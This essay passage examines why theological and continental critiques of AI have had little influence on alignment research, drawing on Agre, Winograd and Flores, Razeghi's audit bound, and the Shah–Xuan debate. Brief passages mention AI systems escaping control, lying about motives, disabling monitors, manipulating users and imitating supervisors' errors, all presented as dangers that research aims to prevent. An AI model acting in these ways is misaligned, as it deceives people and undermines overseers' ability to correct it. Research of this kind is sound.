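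How the money is spent explains more of the separation. *Notre Dame AI Ethics Project Wins $50.8 Million Grant* (Daily Nous, 2025) describes a plan to develop a Christian framework called DELTA (dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency). Notre Dame will organise groups for people in education, pastoral ministry and public life, run programmes for young adults, and invite technology leaders to events and retreats at hubs in Silicon Valley and the north-eastern United States. These retreats might change an engineer's ideas about what to build.

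The Alignment Project funds research with a narrower purpose. Its Canadian partner, CIFAR, lists eleven research areas in its call for proposals, *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), from cryptography and game theory to interpretability. Cognitive science is the closest to the humanities, and the list includes neither philosophy nor theology. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names seven members of the project's advisory board, none from a humanities department.

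That doesn't quite exclude philosophers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* welcomes proposals on unlisted problems if they help to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, or to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A philosopher with an idea about either could apply, but one who thinks the project rests on a mistaken view of intelligence would struggle, because the assessors also judged proposals on feasibility and "actionability". They funded 60 of more than 800 applications, so they also rejected many mathematicians and computer scientists.

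Some moral questions do get into the programme in altered form. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" alongside limited attention and cognitive biases as reasons why people give a model misleading feedback, and asks how to design evaluations that reduce the resulting errors. A theologian might agree about the blind spots and still want to know who is in a position to identify them, or how a person learns to see better. Neither question fits easily into a grant for improving training signals. (Nor is there currently a round to apply to. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the government had announced a second round for the summer.)

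Many theologians are writing for people other than alignment researchers. *Political Theology, Emerging Technologies, and the Common Life* describes a project at Oxford's McDonald Centre, led by a postdoctoral fellow working with the centre's director. They ask about labour, economic democracy, idolatry and the kinds of people and communities that technology produces, and plan a conference for June 2027. They call AI safety important but consider these questions deeper. A better venue wouldn't bring this work to alignment researchers, because most of it isn't about how to train a model.

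Another Oxford group does address engineers. *Faith meets code*, by Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, describes a collaboration of theologians, business leaders and AI engineers that has written an "Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners". An oath appeals to the conscience of the person building the system, so even if it works, it may never lead to a technical paper.

### How analytic philosophers got in

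Analytic philosophers face many of the same barriers. Their journals are slow, they often write alone, few of them can train a model, and the Alignment Project's list has no heading for their field either. Yet laboratories hire them. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote her doctoral thesis on ethics in infinite worlds at New York University. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, trained in political theory at Oxford. These are only the best-known cases, but none of the three came to AI from phenomenology or psychoanalytic theory.

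Gabriel's example also shows that the choice of venue need not matter much. He posted *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* on arXiv in January 2020, months before the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* published it, and alignment researchers have cited it widely. The endorsement and position-paper rules came years later, so a phenomenologist at a university could have tried posting a paper there too.

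But analytic philosophers also had connections in the field. Ahmed credits philosophy graduate students with founding effective altruism, and Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who wrote the books she names as the community's canon, are all philosophers who worked at Oxford. They were writing for readers who would later become alignment researchers or fund them. Later philosophers could be paid to enter the field. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship for philosophers that included Kirk-Giannini.

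We therefore can't tell how much of their success came from their arguments and how much from their connections. A better test would be a continental thinker who already has admirers in the AI industry, and Girard comes closest. *Computational scapegoats* describes his idea of mimetic desire as influential in parts of the AI community, yet none of the three reference lists checked earlier includes him. This fits, but can't confirm, the suspicion that an idea can be well known among people who build AI without being in a form that alignment researchers know how to use.

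## Why do the same words mean different things on each side?

An alignment researcher reading Gadamer's *Truth and Method* would recognise much of its vocabulary, since both literatures often use words like "understanding", "interpretation" and "value". This makes misreading easier, because people are less likely to look up a familiar word and may read on with the wrong meaning.

The table gives rough senses of six shared words, since usage varies on both sides. For each word, the last column has a sentence that most technical readers would accept and many humanistic or theological critics would reject.

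| Word | Technical sense | Humanistic or theological sense | Disputed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A quantity that a system can estimate from people's choices and then try to increase | Something that matters to people within a way of life, and that they may grasp only by living it | "With enough of your choices, we could work out your values." |
| Agent | A system that takes in information and acts to reach a goal | Someone who acts for reasons and can answer for what they did | "A chess program is an agent." |
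| Understanding | The ability to use information correctly, including in new cases | A grasp of meaning that starts from the reader's own situation and may change the reader | "It answered every question about the poem correctly, so it understands the poem." |
| Interpretation | Working out what the numbers inside a model compute | Working out what a text, rule or action means in a particular case | "Once we have the right interpretation, nobody will need to do it again." |
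| Intelligence | The ability to achieve goals in many environments | A capacity to seek truth and live well, which many theologians regard as a gift from God | "Anything that beats people at every task is more intelligent than people." |
| Alignment | Agreement between what a system does and what its developers or users intend | A right relation to what is good, which may require people to change their intentions | "A system that does exactly what its users intend is aligned." |

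"Imitation" and "desire" divide the two sides in a similar way.

The technical sense of "intelligence" follows a 2005 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Jha and colleagues quote: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition, a machine's results determine how intelligent it is. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the Christian teaching that intelligence is a gift and an essential part of how God made people in the divine image. It also describes AI's computational abilities as "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind" (quoted in LaPresse, 2025). An engineer could use a new benchmark to dispute that comparison, but no benchmark can test whether intelligence is a gift. The two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether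 the machine is intelligent.

Technical researchers don't agree on what "alignment" means either, and some of them judge a system by its effects on society, whether or not it does what its developer intends. So a theologian who objects that a model can obey its developer and still do harm is repeating what many AI researchers already believe.

### How a technical word stretches

In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), Philip Agre describes his own experience of moving between the two vocabularies. He earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, tried for several years to reform AI, and then left the field for social science.

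He argues that technical terms in AI have both an everyday meaning and a formal one. When a program "plans" a shopping trip, the result impresses people partly because they know what planning a shopping trip involves. But the program plans only in a sense its programmer has defined in mathematics or code, and people would not have been impressed if the programmer had used an invented word with the same definition.

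The everyday meaning of "plan" also makes it easy to use the word in both a broad and a narrow sense. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan as, roughly, any layered process that can control the order of someone's actions. AI researchers built something much narrower, a structure of symbols that worked like a computer program. When Agre denied that people get through the day by running such programs, his colleagues had the broad sense in mind and thought he was denying that anything orders human behaviour at all.

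This example dates from when programmers wrote an AI system's symbols and rules by hand, and language models aren't made that way. But people may now be stretching the word "preference" in a similar way. In preference learning it means which of two answers somebody picked. In an argument it can come to mean anything a person cares about, so a monk's vow becomes a strong preference for keeping vows. A critic who says a vow is not a preference then seems to make the silly claim that the monk doesn't want to keep it.

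### What counts as an answer

Agre could not have made this criticism as a student. His college had required few humanities courses, and he had absorbed AI's taste for formal definitions so thoroughly that he read every book as a description of how some machine worked. He points out that phenomenology sounds like mysticism to people who read this way, because it seems to describe an impossible machine.

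He got out of the habit slowly. For a couple of years he filled a notebook with episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste-disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He came to believe that AI should start from routine dealings with a familiar world rather than from problem-solving inside the head. He turned to critics of AI to find words for this, including Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who led him to Heidegger. He made progress only when he stopped translating these books into mechanisms and read them as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like.

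Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge* also helped, because its structuralism was close enough to technical thought for him to follow. He was an unusually willing reader, but he still needed a book that resembled what he already knew.

Agre had much less success in bringing the ideas back, and he admits that he tried to force Heidegger on people who didn't want it. Their reply was that if his ideas were better, he should use them to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this demand was wrong for several reasons:

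- A field that requires a working system in every paper will leave useful criticism unpublished.
- His colleagues made claims about knowledge and learning, which sound scientific, but when anyone disputed those claims they fell back on engineering standards, by which only performance matters.
- If he did build a program on different principles, others could always describe it in the old terms, as having plans and knowledge, and conclude that it was nothing new.

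The complaint about publication is weaker today, at least for alignment, because the Alignment Forum publishes many arguments without an accompanying program. The complaint about redescription is harder to dismiss, but it creates a problem for critics too. If an engineer's success with an idea can always count as the old approach absorbing it, no program could show whether the critic was right.

Agre tried to meet the demand. His program RA moved simulated blocks around and reasoned afresh about its situation at every moment instead of following a plan. David Chapman, a fellow student, then wrote most of Pengi, which played a video game in a similar way. Both programs repeated a mistake they were meant to avoid. Both represented their worlds from above, a view that no creature inside those worlds could have. Pengi also had no body to give it a definite location. Anything on the screen could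 matter at any moment, which made it hard for the program to keep track of everything.

Researchers cited the Pengi paper widely. Agre suspects that this was partly luck, since military funders were becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. The field soon named such work "reactive planning", keeping "planning", the word he had been attacking. Researchers adopted something like the paper's technique but little of its philosophy.

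Agre's later advice to critics is more useful than his early campaign. He suggests that they take an assumption they think is mistaken, work out what trouble it should cause in practice, and look for that trouble in real systems. If they find it, engineers have a reason to listen. If they don't, he suggests asking what might have hidden it, such as vague language or the design of an experiment. But he doesn't say when critics should accept that the assumption was harmless, so the method can't show that they are wrong.

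Agre called this combination of building and questioning a "critical technical practice". *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) presents it as a way of treating AI as philosophy in mathematical form. Some researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, did take an interest in the idea. *Reflective HCI Workshop* (Mateas, 2003) announced a workshop on it at one of the field's main conferences.

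### Changing the question

A decade before this memoir, another AI researcher, Terry Winograd, had turned to Heidegger and Gadamer for help with designing software. Winograd had worked on programs that represent language and knowledge, and his co-author, Fernando Flores, had been a finance minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) say that their guiding intuitions about language and thought clashed with their training in mathematics and computer science, and that they felt closer to writers on hermeneutics, phenomenology and biology.

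Winograd and Flores consider questions like "Can computers understand language?", but they aim to "dissolve" such questions more than to solve them. An engineer who asks this question probably wants a yes, a no or a test score. Winograd and Flores reply that the question already assumes a mistaken picture of understanding. A blog post, *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017), reproduces their book's central claim that people who theorise about computers have misread human thought and language, and so build machines as if knowledge were a store of facts and communication were the transfer of information.

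The alternative picture comes largely from Heidegger. A carpenter driving in a nail normally relies on familiarity with hammering, not on a mental description of the hammer. The book takes from Gadamer the view that prejudice, in the literal sense of judging beforehand, makes all interpretation possible. Winograd and Flores conclude that people cannot make all of their implicit beliefs explicit, because whatever they spell out will rest on something else they have left unsaid.

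Although the book sets out to change the question, it also yields a prediction that an engineer could check. A program that works only from facts its programmers have typed in should fail in strange ways whenever the unstated background matters. This was a good diagnosis of many 1980s systems, but it is much weaker for language models, which pick up a great deal of background from text without anyone listing it. A Heideggerian can answer that background from text differs from the kind that comes from living in a world, but the argument is then about what understanding is rather than what the program will get wrong.

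Winograd has since applied the argument to alignment. In *What's up with AI*, slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) calls it naive to assume that there are general human values that anyone could put into words. The slides quote Rousse and Spivak, who describe caring as something people do and are, not something they have, like values on a list. The Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) raises the same concern, citing the 1986 book for the lesson that assumptions about thought and agency always guide technical research and sometimes misguide it.

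This objection fits a written constitution better than it fits preference learning, which researchers developed partly because people struggle to write down what they want. But Winograd also objects to settling what matters "once and for all" and then optimising for it. Developers do something like this when they train a reward model on last year's choices and use it to score this year's answers. Winograd allows for an incremental approach of adding guardrails against particular kinds of response. Developers already work that way, so an engineer could accept his practical advice without reading Heidegger.

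Putting Heidegger to practical use can also annoy people who know his work well. Capurro (1992), in *Informatics and Hermeneutics*, complains that Winograd and Flores took a "short cut". Heidegger describes a tool that turns out to be unusable, a tool that is missing and a thing that gets in the way. In their 1986 book, Winograd and Flores treat such disturbances as "breakdown" and advise designers to anticipate them. According to Capurro, Heidegger's point was that these moments reveal the whole web of purposes in which people live, and he was neither analysing modern technology in those pages nor opposing science. An engineer has little reason to care whether good design advice gets Heidegger right, but it matters a great deal to a hermeneutic philosopher, so a translation can succeed by one field's standards and fail by the other's.

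The Coordinator, the book's own example of better design, also reproduced part of what its designers had criticised, as Pengi did. It was a program for office messages that had users label each message as a request, a promise and so on. This made people pay attention to the structure of their conversations, which, according to the book's theory, they normally notice only when something has gone wrong.

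### From Gadamer to a formula

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), Behrooz Razeghi, an engineer at Harvard, comes closer to the method Agre recommended. Razeghi starts with an idea from hermeneutics, asks where it should cause trouble for alignment, and ends with an inequality.

In Gadamer's view of application, understanding a law and applying it are not separate steps, because a judge finds out what the law requires partly by deciding the case at hand. Suppose a developer wants a model to be helpful and to respect people's independence, and a user asks, "How do I get my mother to stop driving?" The model could suggest tactics, or it could ask what has happened. Both principles are clear, but they don't settle which response is better. That may depend on whether the mother has hit a cyclist or the user is worried only because she has turned eighty.

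Razeghi connects this to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a 2025 study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues of the data used in preference learning. They sorted pairs of answers by whether the relevant principles all favour the same answer (consensus), favour different answers (conflict), or are not decisive (indifference). A large share of the data fell under conflict or indifference. Annotators still had to choose an answer in these cases, and the data record only their choice. They sometimes went against the principles even in cases of consensus. A dataset can therefore appear to follow a developer's principles when annotators settled many of the cases by their own judgement.

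A model trained on such data chooses whether to answer, ask or refuse, and these choices show only in what it writes. But many tests have the model judge prewritten answers. It might score well on these tests and still behave differently when it writes its own answers.

Razeghi puts a limit on how misleading such a test can be. Write x for a prompt and y for a response. Let P be the probability of each prompt and response when people use the model, and let Q be the probability of the same pair in the audit data. Assume that the prompts themselves are equally common in both. A loss function gives every response a score for how bad it is, from 0 up to some maximum, L_max. R_gen is the average loss in real use, and R_disc is the average loss on the audit data. The paper's bound is

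|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ 2 × L_max × TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for every possible pair, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|.

It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the model responds to questions like the one about the mother with a direct answer 80 per cent of the time and asks for clarification 20 per cent of the time, while the audit data are split 50/50. Then

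TV = ½ (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3.

Suppose that answering directly always fails here, with a loss of 1, and that asking is fine, with a loss of 0. The average loss is then 0.8 in real use but only 0.5 on the audit data. The audit understates the loss by 0.3, which is the largest error possible with losses between 0 and 1.

The formula as printed gives 0.6 for this example. That is a correct upper limit but twice as large as it needs to be. The factor of 2 is necessary only if losses can be negative. If a bad response scored 1 and a good one scored −1, the averages would be 0.6 in use and 0 in the audit, and the gap really would be 0.6. When losses run from 0 to L_max, one can subtract half of L_max from all of them. Both averages fall by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same, but no loss is now further than L_max/2 from zero. The 2 cancels, which leaves

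|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ L_max × TV(P, Q).

The distance is an average over all prompts, so it can be small even when the model is far from the data on some of them. If only a quarter of requests are ambiguous like this, and the model matches the data on the rest, the overall distance falls to 0.075. An auditor could be reassured by that total and still be badly wrong about the requests that the principles don't settle.

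The bound is less useful than the example suggests, because the example sorts every response into one of two kinds. A model almost never writes the exact sentences in a dataset, so if the auditor compares responses word for word, the distance will be close to 1 and the formula will give only the obvious limit that the error cannot exceed the maximum loss. To get a more informative number, someone has to group the responses. They must decide, for instance, whether "Talk to her doctor, but has something happened?" is an answer or a question, and assume that the direct answers in the data are about as bad as the ones the model writes. Grouping responses requires interpretation, which is the problem the formula was supposed to help with.

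The loss function raises the same difficulty. Someone has to judge the case to supply a number for how bad it was to answer the user directly, and the principles don't settle that judgment any more than they did before. Razeghi acknowledges that the formula doesn't try to model interpretation. The formula keeps Gadamer's point that a rule leaves its application open, along with the practical consequence that auditors should look at particular cases. The paper also describes in some detail his view that understanding happens within a tradition and can change the person who understands, but nothing in the mathematics corresponds to that view.

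The mathematical argument for the bound doesn't depend on Gadamer. Razeghi calls it "standard", and the same argument would apply equally well to weather forecasts. Machine-learning researchers have long known that a test can mislead when its data differ from the data a system will handle in use. The obvious remedy is to grade responses the model writes itself, and developers already do a lot of this.

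The philosophical premise was also available elsewhere. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Wittgenstein had argued a few years earlier that no rule contains complete instructions for following it. Both belong to the analytic tradition, which alignment researchers already draw on. Buyl and colleagues counted cases in real training data and found evidence that the problem is common.

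Gadamer's hermeneutics may still have drawn Razeghi's attention to the moment when an annotator has to choose, even if he could have stated and proved his result without it. Another of his proposals stays closer to its source than the formula does. Razeghi suggests that annotators or models should record why they put one principle above another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision. He doesn't test this, but a developer could ask one group of annotators to give reasons and another only to pick answers, then check which group's members agreed more often when the principles conflict.

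## What reasons do alignment researchers have for setting these critiques aside?

Slow journals and ambiguous words can keep alignment researchers from finding or understanding a critique, but some have understood such critiques well enough and still decided to work on something else. Their reasons are that they don't need a theory of the good, that they have little time and need results they can test, that sceptics were wrong about what machines could do, and that much of the writing is too obscure to check.

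### Preventing catastrophe without defining the good

In a 2020 talk, Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that alignment researchers draw on a narrow range of philosophy. They tend to model people as reward maximisers, equate rationality with maximising expected value, and judge actions by their outcomes. Xuan offered Confucian ethics as an alternative. Game theorists usually explain social norms as a product of individual preferences, but on one reading of Confucius the norms come first, because people can't express or even understand respect without shared conventions. On this view, it would be a mistake for a system to start by learning each person's preferences separately and then try to balance them.

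Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, replied that this criticism would matter a great deal, and the field would be too parochial, if the plan were to define "the good" and have a superintelligent system maximise it. He expected instead that people would give AI systems larger and larger tasks, such as investing money or running a company, and that the danger would be a system pursuing its task in ways that work against people. In his view, researchers need a general method for making a system do a particular task as people meant it, while markets, regulation and public pressure can settle which tasks to give it, as they do with other technologies.

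Xuan answered that getting a machine to follow common sense may be about as hard as defining the good, since common sense includes moral sense. Shah pointed out that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that GPT-3 had already learned some from text. When another reader objected that children learn right from wrong too, Shah agreed but said the two plans differ in how much error they can tolerate. A child's idea of goodness would be dangerous if a powerful system maximised it, but much less so if the system used it only to avoid doing anything extreme.

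Shah suspected that most alignment researchers were closer to the view he was rejecting, so his reply doesn't represent the whole field. But OpenAI researchers later based their plans on a view similar to his. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) lists "No need to solve human values" among its assumptions. The assumption is only that developers can make a superhuman research model safe enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" before anyone has answered the hard questions about what people value and how to combine their values. The paper adds that its assumptions aren't necessarily valid and that researchers should check them.

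If Shah is right, many critics and alignment researchers are working on different problems. Kasirzadeh observes in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* that papers on incorporating many people's values into AI alignment show little concern with safety. One group could work out whose values a chatbot should express while another works out how to stop a model from disabling its monitors, and neither would need the other's results.

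### How much philosophy does avoiding catastrophe take?

Shah's argument works only if people can recognise a catastrophe without first settling contested values. This is easy in the worst cases, since a Thomist, a utilitarian and a follower of Heidegger can all agree that a machine shouldn't kill everyone.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues as a starting point in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that it doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to classify killing all humans, escaping the developer's control and lying about one's motives as undesirable. He also denies that anyone must solve consciousness or the foundations of ethics before building advanced AI. In his view, a concept like honesty only needs to withstand the pressure that a particular system will put on it, and a system that tries to be honest will put less pressure on it than one that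 tries to be as honest as possible.

But he thinks some philosophy is unavoidable, because AI systems will have to extend human concepts to situations people have never faced. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean extending them in ways people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling this "correct" philosophy because there may be no objectively right answer, especially in ethics. He expects advanced systems to be able to do it, and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to.

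His main example is manipulation. Systematic manipulation of people by AI could itself be a catastrophe, yet philosophers have no good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser will constantly face hard cases. Often it can't ask people about them, because people may not understand the case or there may be no time.

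Asking people what they prefer can also influence their answer. Suppose a patient will agree to an operation if the AI mentions the survival rate first, and refuse if it mentions the death rate first. The AI could ask her which order she would consider fair. But if it can predict that one wording of this question will lead her to choose the first order and another wording the second, its choice of wording still determines whether she agrees to the operation.

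Carlsmith would postpone many philosophical questions until safe AI systems can help with them. Researchers can't postpone the question of manipulation, because the systems that help them will already be able to manipulate them. So Shah's argument covers the obvious disasters but not manipulation, and critics who write about how people come to believe and want things may have something to contribute.

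Dale and Saad raise a more general objection in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for survival and reproduction, which gives us reason to doubt that those beliefs track moral truth. Dale and Saad argue that this affects both how to state the alignment problem and which solutions are acceptable. Shah could reply that a system can do a task as intended even if its user's morals are an accident of evolution. That seems right for booking a flight, but less so for advising a government, where it may be unclear what the user would intend after thinking it through.

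Carlsmith's middle position doesn't necessarily help continental philosophers. He describes a largely analytic kind of philosophy, in which someone proposes a definition, tests it on unusual cases and adjusts the definition or their intuitions until they fit. But he wants training examples of people extending a principle while dealing with a real situation, more than the theoretical arguments that fill most academic papers. Novelists and confessors have left many records of such reasoning. Carlsmith also lists the "linguistic and narrative sensitivity" of poetry and literature among the abilities that good philosophy draws on.

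### Short of time and in need of tests

Burns and colleagues also show what alignment researchers mean by testable work. They asked how people could supervise a model much smarter than themselves. Since no such model was available, they used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained it on correct answers, then had it label new examples, and it got some of them wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers.

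Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the large model trained on its labels scores 75, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90, then training on the small model's labels recovers 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It did much worse on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF.

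The group worried that future models might learn to predict their supervisors' mistakes and repeat them. To test an extreme version, they added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence like "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made copying trivial, and the average share of the gap recovered with ordinary training fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They had raised an objection to their own method and shown in the same paper that it could be serious. Researchers who work this way understandably lose patience with objections that come without an experiment.

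Another reason is time pressure. Burns and colleagues argue that researchers must solve the alignment problem before it becomes serious, because even one failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic.

But this kind of test works only where someone already has the correct answers. Some of the 22 language datasets cover ethics, and the researchers have to treat their labels as true. If people disagree about whether a sales pitch was manipulative, the score will measure agreement with whoever wrote the labels. Researchers who insist on such scores will tend to study questions with settled answers. Burns and colleagues warn of a related mistake, that empirical alignment work often prioritizes usefulness today over resemblance to the future problem.

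Alignment researchers have the same argument among themselves about the mathematical work known as agent foundations. A forum comment, *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking*, objects that theorists who can't imagine a relevant experiment have "precisely zero means" of finding out that their theory doesn't suit the question. Defenders reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith also expects alignment to need a lot of research that experiments can't easily check. A lack of experiments therefore can't be the whole reason the field ignores Heidegger, since it makes room for untestable work when its members think the subject is important enough.

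The argument that researchers lack the time has also weakened. Shah told Xuan that a field of a million researchers should pursue many different approaches, while a field of five almost certainly shouldn't. He was defending the focus on deep learning, but the same reasoning would justify a small field in not reading hermeneutics. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers, so the field is now large enough that a handful of people could spend a few months on Gadamer with little effect on everyone else's work.

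Short deadlines don't rule out slow research either, because AI systems may be able to continue work that people leave unfinished, as Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. The OpenAI plan similarly relies on a model to do much of the later alignment research, though somebody would still have to tell that model which questions are worth asking.

### Forecasts that failed

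Many sceptics, most famously Dreyfus, said or implied that machines could never do things they now do. An engineer who has watched one supposed limit after another disappear may reasonably expect the next objection from the same source to fail too.

In the exchange between Xuan and Shah, Xuan thought that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning were unlikely to grasp promises in a way that carried over to new situations, unless designers built in something like formal logic. Xuan never claimed that capable AI was impossible. Shah replied that GPT-3 and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, should make people rethink what this kind of training can't produce. Language models can now explain what a promise commits someone to in situations they have never seen, without anyone having written in the logic by hand, which supports Shah's view. This ability doesn't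 show that a model can be relied on to keep its own promises.

How much a failed forecast counts against a critic's other claims depends on how the claims are connected. Suppose a critic holds that a computer will never translate well because good translation requires understanding and understanding requires a body. When a computer does translate well, at least one of those two premises is false, but the translation doesn't show which.

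A rough calculation shows the effect on each claim. Say you thought it 50 per cent likely that understanding requires a body. You expected good machine translation with a probability of 20 per cent if that was true and 80 per cent if it was false. After you see the translation, your confidence should fall to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The same critic also claimed that people who rely on machine translation will stop learning languages. If good machine translation was equally likely whether or not this claim was true, its arrival is not evidence for or against the claim, though in practice you might trust the critic's judgement a little less. If anything, the claim is more urgent now, because nobody would rely on a bad translator.

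The critic can defend the claim about bodies by saying that it never implied anything about translation. That reply is legitimate, but the claim then predicts less, which gives an engineer less reason to act on it.

Alignment researchers don't discard all of their own old ideas when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Much early theory concerned idealised agents that calculate the best way to reach a fixed goal, but developers ended up building language models. Researchers still kept the early theorists' worry that a system might deceive its overseers. The critics' ideas also deserve to be judged individually after a bad forecast.

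### Obscure writing

Luke Muehlhauser made this complaint bluntly in his 2011 LessWrong post *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, writing that large parts of philosophy, including continental philosophy, "often don't even try to be clear, rigorous, or scientifically respectable". Later that year he became head of the Singularity Institute, an early alignment organisation. He thought only somewhat better of analytic philosophy, because he believed it relied on intuitions without asking how the brain produces them. He advised people with new problems to try cognitive science and AI first.

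The standard behind this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007). Yudkowsky, a founder of both LessWrong and alignment research, tells readers to ask what any belief leads them to expect and what it rules out. His example of a belief that fails this test comes from literary criticism. An English professor teaches that a novelist is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation", but can explain each term only by the other. A student could pass a quiz on this without learning anything about the books.

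Yudkowsky made up those terms, so they were bound to fail. An earlier version of the essay used "post-utopian", and a reader objected that this label does mean something. You might expect a post-utopian novel to have characters who have lost faith in plans for a perfect society, and you could check by reading it.

"Continental philosophy" can be an insult between alignment researchers. In the LessWrong post *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, IanWS, who had studied French thought at college, describes recognising the feeling of following one abstraction to the next without being able to find the original assumptions. The main example of what to avoid is Lacan, who put his theory of desire into pseudo-algebraic symbols. IanWS exempts some continental thinkers, including Alain Badiou, who builds on set theory, and says the post isn't an attack on agent foundations as such.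 Commenters replied that the comparison was unfair to agent foundations, and one said it confused vague prose with needless formulas, which call for different remedies.

Obscurity is a good reason to put a book down when there are clearer ones to read, but it isn't evidence that the book is wrong. Alignment researchers have been more patient with difficult writing of their own. Muehlhauser complained that Yudkowsky's best ideas were scattered across hundreds of posts in a private vocabulary. A professional philosopher commented that he had sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to five leading experts, and that those who replied hadn't understood its main idea. Both wanted someone to write the ideas up more clearly, and neither concluded that there was nothing to write up. A sympathetic reader of Lacan would also ask for a clearer account.

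The objection that a claim can't be shown wrong is more serious, at least for claims about what machines can do, than it is for claims about what people ought to do. No observation could disprove the rule "Don't manipulate your users" either, and alignment researchers rely on it all the time.

### When is a critique "missed"?

All four reasons are good enough to justify ignoring some critiques, but none justifies ignoring all of them. The objections about imitation, bodies, desire and alignment itself therefore need separate verdicts, and there are four possible ones:

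- Missed: the objection's premises hold, it implies a different prediction or a different design, and it was available before researchers acted on the same point.
- Rightly set aside: a premise fails, or nothing practical follows from the objection.
- Found independently: the objection is sound and useful, but researchers reached the same point by another route.
- Open: the evidence doesn't yet settle whether the premises hold or what follows from them.

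Gadamer had argued in print by 1960 that a rule does not settle how it should be applied. His point is sound, and it gives developers a reason to look at how annotators decide hard cases. But Buyl and colleagues apparently found the practical part of the problem independently, through preference data.

Alignment researchers can rightly set aside a true objection if it gives developers no reason to build or test anything differently. For example, a theologian might show that people have begun to treat chatbots as oracles, and that this is idolatry. That may matter enormously to a church or a parent, but alignment researchers can leave it to them if it has no such implication for developers.

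## Did alignment research miss the objection to imitation?

In paragraphs 99 and 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo objects that AI imitates human understanding and care without having either. He also worries that people who get used to imitated care may come to want real relationships less.

Plato made a similar complaint about painters and poets in book X of the *Republic*. A carpenter has to know something about beds to make one, but a painter only has to know how a bed looks from one side. Plato thought that an imitator who can't tell good from bad will copy whatever an ignorant public admires. He also believed that people who enjoy weeping with a hero at the theatre find it harder to control their own grief at home.

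Between them, Leo and Plato make three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Imitation is not understanding.
- A copy carries the faults of what it copies.
- Imitated care may weaken people's wish for real relationships.

(Girard's theory of mimetic desire is about imitation by people, so it raises a separate objection.)

### What next-word training rewards

Pretraining is imitation in a precise sense. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, it adjusts the model's numbers, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

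L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over every position t. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 1 per cent adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the sum than accurate predictions do.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation, and the formula contains no term for truth or goodness. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers complete "Cracking your knuckles gives you" with "arthritis", which is a myth. A model that gives "arthritis" a 70 per cent probability has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives it only 10 per cent, because the statement is false, has an average loss of 1.64, so training would push it towards the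 myth.

Predicting people's words also requires some idea of what they are trying to do. A review that begins "I've used this blender every day for a month" will probably continue differently if the writer sells blenders than if they bought one. A model that infers the writer's purpose from small clues will predict the rest of the review better.

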